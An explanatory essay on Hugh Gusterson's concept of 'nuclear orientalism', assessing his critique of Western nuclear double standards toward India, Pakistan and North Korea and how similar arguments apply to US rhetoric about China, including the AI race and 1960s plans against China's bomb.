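# Hugh Gusterson's "nuclear orientalism" and the criticism of how the West talks about China in the AI race

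## What nuclear orientalism means and where the idea came from

Nuclear orientalism is the belief that Western states are mature and rational enough to hold nuclear weapons and that non-Western states are not. The name comes from Hugh Gusterson, an English anthropologist who has spent his career studying the scientists who design American nuclear weapons. He criticized the belief at length in a 1999 article in *Cultural Anthropology*. Others have since made related criticisms of how Americans talk about China and artificial intelligence.

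Gusterson defined nuclear orientalism in a talk at Harvard in November 2017, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation published. He said that nuclear orientalists, whom he described as "most of us", regard countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America as "too infantile, too immature, and too irresponsible" to have the bomb. They assume that these countries lack democratic self-control, and they attribute foreign bomb programmes to vanity or a wish for attention rather than self-defence. They also think fanatics are more likely to get control of the weapons in these countries, especially Muslim ones, than in developed countries.

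Gusterson criticizes the combination of distrusting "them" with nuclear weapons and trusting "us". Someone who thinks that no state should have nuclear weapons is not a nuclear orientalist, and neither is someone who opposes each new arsenal because more arsenals mean more chances for something to go wrong. Gusterson does not argue that Iran or North Korea should have the bomb. He ended the Harvard talk by calling for abolition, arguing that any country can end up with an irrational leader.

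### Said's paired opposites

"Orientalism" was once the usual name for the scholarly study of Asia and the Middle East. The literary critic Edward Said made it a term of criticism in his 1978 book *Orientalism*, where he defined it as "a Western style for dominating, restructuring and having authority over the Orient" (quoted in Malik, *Orientalism and ahistoricism*, 2021). Said drew on writings from Greek tragedy to colonial scholarship and argued that they shared a discourse, a way of speaking about a subject that makes some claims seem obvious and others unthinkable.

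The discourse works through pairs. In the summary that Gusterson gives in *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), "we" are rational and disciplined where "they" are impulsive and emotional. We are modern and flexible, while they are slaves to ancient passions and routines. We are honest and they are treacherous. Writers rarely need to state both halves. To call a foreign general hot-headed is already to suggest that our own generals keep cool, and a reader may take in the compliment without noticing it. Hence the claim that Orientalism "has less to do with the Orient than it does with 'our' world", as Said put it in *Orientalism is a cultural and a political fact*. On this view a European book about Egypt is good evidence of what Europeans wished to believe about themselves, and may be poor evidence about Egypt. (The pairs do not fit every case. In techno-orientalism, a variant that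 critics first noticed in writing about Japan, the East has the advanced machines and lacks the humanity.)

Malik, who complains that Said neglects history, points to a problem with Said's dates. Said says Orientalism began in roughly the late eighteenth century as an institution for ruling the East, but he also finds a sharp line between East and West as early as the *Iliad*. It is therefore unclear whether colonial rule produced the habit of dividing East from West or merely used it. Gusterson's nuclear version is easier to date. He traces the division of the world into trustworthy and untrustworthy nuclear states to at least a 1970 treaty.

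### The treaty bargain and "nuclear apartheid"

That treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force two years later. The text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. China first tested a device in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff, but did not join the treaty until 1992. India first tested one in 1974, seven years after the cutoff, so it does not qualify. The list is hard to change because any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

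Every other country that joins the treaty promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its civil nuclear plants. In return, Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits each party to negotiate "in good faith" towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. This is a duty to negotiate, with no deadline, and it applies to every member. But only the five had weapons to give up, and the other members have generally read the article as the five powers' side of the deal. Gusterson told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that in the late 1980s and early 1990s most people at the American weapons laboratories had never heard of Article VI. When one warhead designer told him that no such commitment existed,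 Gusterson photocopied the treaty and posted it to him.

By Gusterson's count, 187 countries had signed the NPT by 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and North Korea had left. India objected that the treaty made a temporary inequality permanent. It initially ran for twenty-five years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely while the five recognised nuclear states kept their arsenals. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, called the result "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", after South Africa's system of racial separation. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), he argued that most of the world, including the great powers' allies, lived under nuclear protection, and that only Africa and southern Asia lay outside it. If deterrence works in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" The scholar Ravi Palat also made the charge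 of nuclear apartheid that June, to newspaper readers in New Zealand, under the headline *How Asian tests reveal 'nuclear apartheid'* (Palat, 1998).

The analogy with apartheid is obviously flawed, because one of the five privileged states, China, is neither Western nor white. Singh's grievance was at least as much with Beijing as with Washington. He cited China's attack on India in 1962, its bomb two years later, and its nuclear help to Pakistan, which he called a flagrant violation of the treaty. So the legal division between the five and the rest does not match the cultural division between West and East. Gusterson's own work on Russia gives another example of this mismatch, and shows that legal standing as a nuclear power does not protect a country from the suspicion that it is unfit to be one. According to *Re-Imagining Russian Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (Gusterson), Western security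 experts of the 1980s ranked the Soviet Union alongside the United States, as an enemy with the same technical rationality. In the 1990s Russia kept its warheads and its rights under the treaty, but the experts demoted it to the group of poor and chaotic countries from which nuclear material might leak.

### May 1998

India exploded three nuclear devices underground on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. Politicians from both parties in Washington were immediately alarmed. "If Pakistan tests the bomb, we are on the edge of nuclear warfare," Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, said on television after the Indian tests. After Pakistan's tests, the Republican Senator John McCain said the world was "closer to nuclear war" than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. David Albright, who ran a liberal arms-control institute,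 doubted that the two governments could keep a conventional conflict from accidentally becoming nuclear.

Gusterson collected these remarks in his 2006 paper, calling such reactions "immoderate" and treating them as examples of the discourse, but some are better examples than others. One could predict war between any two hostile neighbours with new arsenals, whatever one thought of their maturity, and nothing in Moynihan's or McCain's words depends on a low view of South Asians. Albright's doubt was about competence, which is much closer to the belief Gusterson describes. Even so, a critic has to show that Albright would not have had the same doubt about the Americans and the Russians.

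### Gusterson among the weapons scientists

Gusterson came to the subject as an opponent of nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s he worked in San Francisco for the campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race, which once had him argue in front of high-school pupils with a man who designed warheads at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that do this work. He told Dreifus in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (2002) that he was shocked to find he liked the man. Stanford had admitted him to study the anthropology of Africa, but he gave that up and, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, moved to the town of Livermore in 1987.

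Gusterson had no security clearance and could go no further into the laboratory than its cafeteria, so he studied its employees as an anthropologist would study a village, by joining in their daily lives. Over two years he lived in three houses with people who worked at the lab, attended many churches, and joined the singles' group and the laboratory's baseball and basketball teams. His first informant, a designer who had escaped from North Korea as a young man, talked for three hours and then gave him the names of five colleagues, who suggested others. Gusterson published the resulting book, *Nuclear Rites*, in 1996.

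Gusterson had expected the weapons scientists to be Reagan Republicans, but he met more liberals than conservatives, and some had marched against the Vietnam War. About 70 per cent were active Christians. In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a TEDx talk, he recalled that most of them nevertheless agreed that Western countries were stable, mature and rational enough to have the bomb, unlike countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. They felt it would have been unethical to design weapons for those countries, but saw designing them in California as a way of keeping the peace.

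Gusterson circulated a first version of the argument, *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (Gusterson, 1991), as a working paper seven years before the alarm over the South Asian nuclear tests of 1998. It began, "When we speak about others, we are most revealing about ourselves." Scholars usually cite the 1999 article, "Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination", which Gusterson reprinted in 2004 in *People of the Bomb*, a collection that mixes fieldwork with close readings of what security experts write. A short 2006 paper for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presents the case to policy readers as a reply to four common arguments about poverty, unstable deterrence, technical safety and political maturity. In a 2017 talk at Harvard, Gusterson added the example of President Donald Trump, who had threatened before the United Nations to "totally destroy" North Korea. He reported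 that students who used to dismiss the argument were reconsidering it.

### What quotations from experts can show

Gusterson draws partly on interviews, but much of his argument rests on published remarks by officials, physicists and columnists. An anthropologist first asks what sort of community lets a speaker make such a remark without expecting a challenge, whereas a historian of the Indian bomb might ask whether the remark is accurate about India. Carol Cohn had already applied this technique, discourse analysis, to nuclear affairs in "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals", a study of how American defence experts talk. In *The rational world of defense intellectuals revisited*, Larkin still finds Cohn's study highly relevant four decades later.

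Gusterson deliberately quotes people who otherwise disagree. Kenneth Adelman, a hawkish senior official under Reagan, feared "some miserable Third World country" that might use the bomb out of "desperation or incivility". Hans Bethe, a physicist many revered for his work on disarmament, wanted weapons to stay in the hands of "more responsible countries" as a deterrent. Both took for granted that some countries are less fit than others to have nuclear weapons, so party politics is unlikely to be the reason for the belief. Gusterson calls such beliefs "falsely obvious", a phrase he borrows from the French theorist Roland Barthes.

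Showing that what seems obvious is false takes a further step, which one can call the double-standard test. One applies the charge against the other country to one's own and checks whether the contrast still holds. For example, an American president condemns North Korea for testing a missile in the same week that the United States tests one. If testing a missile proves that a country is reckless, then both countries are reckless.

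A few well-chosen quotations can show that an assumption is respectable across the political spectrum, but not how common it is, because readers don't learn how many experts said something else. Gusterson's interviews help a little, since he heard the same view from most of the scientists he got to know, but those scientists worked at American weapons laboratories and had often recommended one another to him.

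The method also doesn't settle whether a remark is true. Michael Krepon, a liberal arms-control expert, said that India had tested for reasons of domestic politics and national pride, not security. Gusterson thinks this casts America as serious and India as frivolous, and he objects that India has a nuclear-armed China on its border. But a critic in Himal Southasian's *India doomsday clock* made an argument close to Krepon's, saying that India was militarily safer in 1998 than a decade earlier and that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real reason for the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* credits both a consensus among Indian leaders that the country needed the weapons and a public desire for recognition. Krepon may well have been half right, and a critic who shows that a claim is condescending still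 has to address whether it is accurate.

A further difficulty with the idea that fears reveal the fearful, which Gusterson takes from anthropological work on risk, is that it applies to everybody. A reviewer of *Nuclear Rites* in MIT Technology Review noted that he cites the theory that environmental activists respond less to real threats than to triggers in their own background, and protested that the work done at Livermore has had human consequences that go beyond ideology. By the same theory, dread of the American arsenal would mainly reflect the backgrounds of peace campaigners. Judging whose fears are sound requires looking beyond the quotations to the weapons and the people in charge of them.

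After Livermore, Gusterson interviewed weapons scientists in Russia. In *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists*, he admits that he saw them as a variant of the designers he already knew and not enough as Russians. He had not thought through the risk, to them and to himself, of such conversations in a state where surveillance and arbitrary detention were a more serious prospect than in the United States. He had overlooked a difference between the two countries, whereas an orientalist would exaggerate it.

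## Gusterson's case against four common arguments, and the objections to it

In 2006, Gusterson set out to answer four familiar arguments: that poor countries cannot afford nuclear weapons, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lack the technical maturity to keep the weapons safe, and that they lack the political maturity to be trusted with them. He contends that all four depend on the same double standard, and that nuclear history does not support it. Some of his replies are much stronger than others.

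### The cost of the bomb

After India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, a Washington official remarked, "I don't see how this is going to grow more rice." In 1998 the *Washington Post* columnist Mary McGrory complained that "two large, poor countries in desperate need of schools, hospitals, and education" were spending billions on the bomb. Gusterson grants that such statements are "not necessarily wrong", but objects that Americans rarely apply the same reasoning to their own country. In the 1990s, by his figures, the United States spent 4 per cent of its national product on the military and India spent 2.8 per cent. The United States had borrowed to pay for its forces in almost all of the previous twenty-five years, while 36 million Americans lived below the official poverty line. Gusterson adds that American taxpayers had been told for decades that nuclear weapons were a bargain, and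 that they ought to be a bargain for India too.

Page and Thakur (2020), in *Nuclear Weapons*, put American spending on these weapons between 1940 and 2011 at an estimated $8.7 trillion. They criticize the expense in rich and poor states alike, which is the consistent way to make the argument.

Gusterson's percentages, however, cover all military spending, and they don't show how little a poor country has to spare. In 1998 the average Indian income, at market exchange rates, was less than a fiftieth of the American one. Spending a smaller share of a much smaller income can still cause more hunger and untreated illness. So Gusterson shows that American officials were badly placed to lecture India about its priorities, but they may still have been right.

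### Deterrence, as a worked example of the test

The argument about deterrence best shows how the double-standard test works, because it rests on missile flight times, which can be measured. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile fired by one would reach the other within minutes. With so little time, a government cannot easily check whether an alarm is false, and it may fire at once for fear of losing its weapons on the ground. The United States and Russia supposedly had more time during the Cold War. Michael Lev, whom Gusterson quotes, wrote that their missiles would have needed "more than half an hour" to reach their targets.

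The same charge can be made against the superpowers. Land-based missiles took half an hour to fly from one continent to another, but both sides also had submarines that could fire from close to the other's coast, and around 1960 the United States placed Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. Some Soviet and American cities could therefore also be hit within minutes.

Gusterson adds that the superpowers increased the risk of a first strike by putting several accurate warheads on each missile. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys about 50 missiles and has none left, so striking first is foolish. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. Each side then has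 reason to fire first and to fear that the other will, which was the "use-it-or-lose-it" problem of the 1980s. India and Pakistan did not have such missiles in 1998, and Gusterson concludes that the supposed contrast between a stable West and an unstable South Asia "looks upside down".

The danger continued after the Cold War. Blair and Panofsky (2007) wrote that Russia and the United States still kept part of their missile forces on hair-trigger alert and could launch the equivalent of about 70,000 Hiroshima bombs between them within a few minutes of an order.

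The claim about flight times therefore fails the test, but Gusterson considers only how the submarines shorten the warning of an attack. They are also very hard to find, so a government that has them can absorb an attack and still retaliate. That gives it a reason to wait, which neither India nor Pakistan had in 1998. The two countries had also fought three wars since 1947 and disputed a border in Kashmir, whereas the superpowers never fought each other directly on any such scale. Someone could fear a nuclear war in South Asia on those grounds without thinking Indians or Pakistanis any more excitable than Americans. India also tested its own multiple-warhead missile in March 2024, so the technical comparison is now dated.

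### Keeping the weapons safe

One argument is that a country new to nuclear weapons may lack the locks, sensors and trained crews that keep a weapon from going off by accident or on an unauthorized order. David Albright expressed this kind of doubt about India and Pakistan in 1998. Gusterson replies that the American safety record is less reassuring than this argument assumes.

That record includes several close calls. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs near Goldsboro. Five years later a mid-air collision over Palomares, Spain, scattered plutonium across farmland. In November 1979 a training program made screens at the American air-defence command show a massive Soviet attack. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they were on board.

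These accidents disprove the idea that Americans are naturally careful with nuclear weapons. They are also fairly good evidence that newer nuclear states will have accidents, since the United States had more money and more engineers than any of them. In March 2022, for example, India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Gusterson's reply therefore refutes the contrast between the United States and newer nuclear states, but it doesn't show that the danger of accidents is any smaller.

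New nuclear states may even have an advantage here, because fewer things can go wrong with a small arsenal. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes this point in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with Kenneth Waltz. Although Sagan is one of the best-known pessimists about proliferation, he recommends that the United States and Russia become more like some of the newer nuclear states, which had few weapons, stored them in separate parts and kept the warheads under civilian control.

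### Political maturity

William Potter, a liberal arms-control analyst, wrote that public opposition could affect nuclear decisions in democracies such as Japan, West Germany, Sweden and Canada, but he expected fear of public opinion to be "marginal" in many developing countries without a strong democratic tradition. Gusterson quoted him in the Harvard talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, and replied that the United States, Britain and France had all decided to build the bomb without public or legislative debate. He also quoted a complaint in *Forbes* that North Korea's sovereignty "inheres in just one man", and answered it with President Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and "in 25 minutes, millions of people will be dead".

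However, Potter's four democracies are different from Gusterson's three. None of the four built the bomb, and in Sweden, which seriously considered building one in the 1950s, a public campaign helped to stop it. Gusterson does not refute Potter's modest claim that voters can sometimes restrain a democracy, but he does refute the more flattering belief that Western publics chose their arsenals and now control them.

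Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, comes to a similar view from political theory. He thinks democracies have some real advantages, since leaders who start disastrous wars often suffer politically. But a nuclear crisis leaves no time for deliberation, and any government, elected or not, faces pressure to give one person the power to launch.

In 2017 Gusterson used Donald Trump as his example. His students had begun to ask whether anyone could stop the president from using nuclear weapons on his own authority, and he told them that in theory no one could. He said Trump "disturbingly resembles the most cartoonish versions of Kim Jong-un". The example is a fair answer to the claim that elections guarantee a temperate leader, but a weaker one to the claim that institutions matter. American voters removed Trump in 2020 and brought him back in 2024, while North Koreans cannot vote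 Kim in or out of office.

### The child, the fanatic and the rogue

Gusterson pays as much attention to images as to arguments. The most common image in the Harvard talk is the badly behaved child. The *New York Times* wondered whether North Korea was "just jealous of all the attention that Iran has been getting". Robert Einhorn, later a senior State Department adviser on arms control, spoke of times when the North Koreans "act up", and cartoonists draw Kim as an infant who wants to be noticed. Gusterson also discusses the Muslim fanatic and the "rogue state", which he thinks took over the Soviet Union's role in American military planning.

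Comparing North Korea to a child having a tantrum has practical consequences, because it implies that other countries should manage the North rather than answer its complaints. Gusterson's *What Commentators Get Wrong (and Right) About North Korea* contrasts this picture with the view of Leon Sigal, an expert who thinks North Korea tests weapons to signal displeasure when it feels threatened or betrayed. Diplomacy might work if Sigal is right, but there is little point in negotiating with a country that is simply irrational. Gusterson's example is a barrage of missile tests while the United States and South Korea were rehearsing air attacks with 240 warplanes. The *Washington Post* mentioned the exercise in its eighth paragraph and said that the tests "coincided" with it, while the *New York Times* described the tests as a counter to the exercise and recalled that American bombing had levelled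 the North in the 1950s.

Demeaning language may also make the bomb more attractive. India's defence minister, George Fernandes, conceded in 1998 that the weapon was morally unacceptable, but asked why five nuclear nations should tell India how to behave. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, made a similar protest in 2019. Bass, who quotes both men, warns that citizens of nuclear states who ignore such arguments help to confirm that the rich world is arrogant. Politicians who want a bomb have a motive to complain of insults, so their speeches alone are weak evidence. But Bass also cites George Perkovich's history of the Indian programme, which gives the idea some independent support because it found that a wish to repudiate colonialism was among the programme's motives.

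### The American press on North Korea

Gusterson's "Paranoid, Pot-bellied Stalinist Gets Nuclear Weapons", published in *The Nonproliferation Review* in March 2008, studied these habits in American print coverage of the North Korean weapons programme and the collapse of the Agreed Framework. The media he examined included the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the Associated Press and *USA Today*. Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal, North Korea was to give up its reactor and the United States was to provide two that were less suited to making bombs.

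According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nut Gets Nukes* (2008), Gusterson found a "simplistic narrative" about North Korean duplicity in press coverage, although neither side had fully kept the bargain. Reporters relied on unnamed American officials and proliferation specialists in Washington, and seldom called experts in South Korea. In October 2002, for instance, they reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. Four years later, *Newsweek* reported that diplomats now blamed a translation error, and that the North Koreans had actually claimed a right to nuclear weapons. Gusterson wanted newspapers to name the officials who make such accusations, consult a wider range of experts and keep Kim Jong Il's oddities out of the news.

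That July, the journal printed three letters and Gusterson's reply under the title *Controversy over Coverage of North Korea* (2008). William Dorman, a retired professor of government and journalism, agreed with Gusterson and thought the press had made the same mistakes before the invasion of Iraq. Hyunjin Seo, a former South Korean journalist who had reported from North Korea a dozen times, also largely agreed. In her own study of American and South Korean reports on the six-party nuclear talks, about 60 per cent of the quoted sources were officials of the reporter's own country. But she thought Gusterson had underestimated how hard it is to get a North Korean official to say anything new.

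Glenn Kessler of the *Washington Post*, some of whose articles Gusterson had criticized, called the study "cherry-picked". He pointed out that within days of the supposed admission, the *Post* had run a 1,200-word article by Doug Struck about North Korea's complaints against the United States. He said that early reports improve as more sources come forward, and accused Gusterson of lumping editorials together with news. He was at least partly right about the editorials, because the phrase in Gusterson's title came from Bill Keller, who was then a columnist and free to criticize dictators harshly.

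Gusterson replied that he had accused the papers of muffling North Korea's side, not censoring it, and that Struck's article had appeared on page 18. He then tested Kessler's claim about improvement by rereading Kessler's own work. Don Oberdorfer, a former *Post* correspondent, had written in the paper that North Korean officials denied making any admission. Gusterson found that Kessler's six main articles from the following weeks all repeated the admission as fact. This finding damages Kessler's claim that he often reported the denial, because it covers the period that mattered most.

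Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control analyst who sat on a panel about the study, also tended to side with Gusterson. In Arms Control Wonk's *Who Debunked the UEP?* (2008), he noted that doubts about the uranium programme had appeared early in a trade newsletter and in *USA Today*, while the *Times* and the *Post* were asking only when it would produce a bomb. But in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern uranium enrichment plant.

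Orientalism may not explain the coverage. Lee, Baek and Jeong (2020), in *Is Mr. Kim a "Nuclear Madman" or a "Reasonable Leader"?*, analysed 2,045 news articles about Kim Jong-un from four South Korean and two American newspapers between 2012 and 2018. They found more negative than positive portrayals in both countries, but South Korea's conservative papers became much kinder to Kim after a government that favoured engagement took office in 2017. Koreans writing about Koreans are unlikely to be expressing a Western view of the East, and the change of tone suggests that newspapers follow their governments. Seo's figure also supports this explanation. The Conversation's *Hermit kingdom, nuclear nation* reports similar labels in Australian media, but Australia is both a Western country and an American ally, so its coverage cannot show whether orientalism or government policy explains the labels.

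In 2008, Gusterson warned against simply reversing the usual story. He comes close to doing so in his later column, where he writes that the United States broke its promise about the reactors and "so" North Korea went ahead with its weapons.

### Abolition or equal access

Bass objects that even if Gusterson is right about every accident and every hypocrisy, it does not follow that more countries should have the bomb. He calls this inference the argument from consistency. If having the weapons is wrong, another country's wrong does not excuse one's own. Societies reasonably restrict dangerous things, and one neighbour's flamethrower is no reason for everyone on the street to get one. He adds that if the Americans and the Soviets had destroyed each other over Cuba in 1962, no other country would have complained of being denied the same fate. Mao did take consistency seriously, and soon after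 China's first test his government offered to help Indonesia get the bomb.

None of this counts against Gusterson, who wants to abolish nuclear weapons, and Bass also thinks the case against new arsenals applies to the old ones. It does count against anyone who uses Gusterson's history to defend an Iranian or North Korean bomb. Someone who gives up the contrast between mature and immature countries can no longer say that the present nuclear states earned their status by good behaviour. That leaves three consistent positions: trying to keep rivals disarmed purely as a matter of power, welcoming more nuclear states, or working to disarm them all.

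Waltz concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is "more to be welcomed than feared" because he thought deterrence does not require subtle leaders. In his view, leaders need only notice that a nuclear war would ruin them, and a few weapons that can survive an attack are enough to make this obvious. He also made a charge much like Gusterson's. Many Westerners, he wrote, seem to view the people of the Third World "in the old imperial manner" as "lesser breeds without the law", a phrase from Kipling.

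Sagan rejects that conclusion without doubting the intelligence or emotional stability of foreign leaders. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he focuses on military organisations, which follow routines, protect their budgets and plan for victory with little thought for what comes afterwards. He looks for these failings first in the United States, as a "tough test" of his theory, because its military is supposed to be professional and under firm civilian control.

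He finds many of them. Senior American officers still favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union after presidents had ruled it out. In 1953 General Nathan Twining warned that inaction would leave American survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians", meaning the Soviets. The Strategic Air Command resisted changing its reliance on vulnerable overseas bases until civilian analysts took the matter to its superiors, and the navy's leaders did not want missile submarines. The Livermore pamphlet that Gusterson quoted at Harvard praised the "restraint" of the superpowers, but on the American side much of that restraint came from civilians who overruled their generals.

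Sagan then argues that the danger is greater where nobody can overrule the generals. The Pakistani military had directly governed the country for more than half its history, and in 1965 it attacked India to seize Kashmir before an expected Indian build-up was complete. Sagan is still claiming that some countries are less fit than others to have the bomb, but he applies the claim to Americans first and bases it on checkable facts about who controls an army. The claim also does not divide East from West, since India's civilians control its generals about as firmly as America's do. His fear of proliferation passes the double-standard test, although none of the newer nuclear states has launched the preventive nuclear attack he worried about.

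### Rivals and interests

Indians have complained of nuclear apartheid, but they often talk about Pakistan much as Americans have talked about India. Runa Das studied official documents and speeches on nuclear cooperation between India and the United States after 2001. According to Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?*, which summarizes her article, American officials treated India as a rational partner that still needed watching. Indian officials in turn claimed to share "democracy, pluralism, and secularism" with the United States, and depicted Pakistan as a home of terrorists and as not fully evolved politically. Das calls this India's own orientalism, though not a simple copy, since many Indians criticized the cooperation.

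The Indian scholar Pratap Bhanu Mehta, whom Bass quotes, called India a "responsible" nuclear power because it was democratic and did not spread the technology, and said that Pakistan and China did not meet that standard. Part of this is true, since the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed in 2004 to passing nuclear technology abroad. Yet India was a democracy when its prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked an election rally in 2019 whether the country was keeping its own bomb for Diwali, the festival of lights and fireworks. If we call every neighbour who talks down to a rival an orientalist, we can no longer use the word to say much about the West.

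Security interests explain much of what is left. In October 1962 the United States risked war to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba while its own Jupiters stood in Turkey. That was a double standard, but Washington objected to the missiles because they were so close, not because it thought the Russians too childish to own them. American policy since then has also tended to separate friends from enemies. Peace Science Digest observes that the United States tolerates Israel's arsenal, and to some extent those of India and Pakistan, but finds North Korea's unacceptable. Prejudice may still shape how officials describe such a policy, and Gusterson's quotations are good evidence of that, but weaker evidence of why the policy exists.

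Missile tests show how hard it can be to separate the two. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) counted more than 28 ballistic missiles launched by eight countries in 2006. It noted that North Korea may have had all the attention, and called this a double standard. North Korea's launches have also been legally different since October 2006, because the United Nations Security Council has forbidden it to launch ballistic missiles. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises.

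## How the criticism was extended to China and artificial intelligence

Gusterson's argument is awkward to apply to China, which is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons and so has little reason to complain of nuclear apartheid. Yet critics of AI race rhetoric, which presents AI as a contest between the United States and China that only one can win, often make arguments much like Gusterson's.

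Critics of how the West talks about China and AI seem to have developed their argument without drawing on Gusterson. Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, set out an early version of her views on the subject in an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big technology companies. She does not cite Gusterson there. He is also absent from the bibliography of Cervantes Noya's *Teorías de la securitización y orientalismo digital sobre China y su hegemonía* (2025), an undergraduate thesis from Madrid. The thesis does cite Said, and McInerney builds on later scholars who applied the idea of Orientalism to East Asia and its machines. Gusterson and these critics therefore share a source in Said, but using the term "nuclear orientalism" for talk about Chinese AI is an analogy.

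Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, likened the contest with China to both the nuclear arms race and the space race. According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to think "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, but they accept that there could be an arms race in military AI.

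That difference weakens the analogy with Gusterson, who wrote about which countries may have nuclear weapons. No treaty lists the countries that may have AI. But "Chips for Peace", a proposal mentioned in the review, would borrow from non-proliferation by restricting access to computing hardware. Someone would then have to decide which governments to trust with that hardware, and Gusterson's argument would apply almost unchanged.

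### The fear of Mao's bomb

Gusterson's argument fits China much better in the early 1960s, when Mao Zedong's government was trying to build a bomb and American officials were discussing how to stop it. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed those discussions from declassified records. In January 1963 President Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main reason to negotiate a test ban with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese programme. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed ways to coerce China, including propaganda, a naval blockade, sabotage, air attacks on nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear strike. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, advised that open force was unrealistic, though it would work better with Soviet help.

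Kennedy sought that help in July through an envoy, Averell Harriman. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. He told Harriman that a bomb would make China more restrained, because those without one shouted the loudest. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, and asked whether the planes carrying the 300 to 500 men would be shot down.

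Some of the language of the time resembles the examples Gusterson collected. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes a warning in a 1960 American intelligence estimate that China's "arrogant self-confidence, revolutionary fervor, and distorted view of the world" might lead it to miscalculate risks. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote of the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and thought China's nuclear plants would be technically easy to destroy. Less than a year after the Soviet leaders had put missiles in Cuba, Kennedy and the government's specialists regarded them as much more responsible about nuclear danger than the Chinese.

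But Mao had given people reasons to worry. He spoke openly of nuclear war as inevitable, and his army had attacked India in 1962. One American proposal is also hard to explain by a belief that Asians were too immature for the bomb. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's director of policy planning, suggested encouraging India to test a nuclear device, and perhaps helping it, so that a non-communist Asian country would "beat Communist China to the punch". He evidently cared more about which side an Asian government was on than about whether Asians could be trusted. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea because the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to anyone.

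Officials also disagreed about China far more than the public alarm suggested. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) collects secret assessments from across the government. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, expected Chinese policy to remain "cautious and rational". Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded in a study of more than 200 pages that China wanted the bomb to deter attacks on its own territory. By contrast, a Pentagon office predicted in October 1964 that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

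One of these documents suggests a more mundane reason for alarming language. In July 1963 the intelligence agencies were about to approve an estimate that China would, on balance, react rationally to having a bomb. One paragraph added that they could not exclude "radical new external courses". Richard Ewing, a State Department analyst, wanted to cut that paragraph, which he thought his colleagues had included so that they could later say they had given a warning. Some version of it stayed. A reader who saw only that paragraph might take it for prejudice, though officials included it at least partly to protect themselves in case the estimate was wrong.

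China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In *Blasts from the Past*, Gavin called the test "a far more terrifying" threat than any Saddam Hussein's Iraq later posed. The test also led President Johnson to appoint a committee that prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rusk had remarked in late 1963 that China accounted for 95 per cent of the American interest in such an agreement.

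By 1972 the United States and China were tacit allies against the Soviet Union. Mao was still in charge, and in the meantime he had launched the Cultural Revolution, which did not suggest that he had become calmer. American opinion of him improved because he had become useful, which is good evidence that judgements about a foreign leader's sanity can follow political interests.

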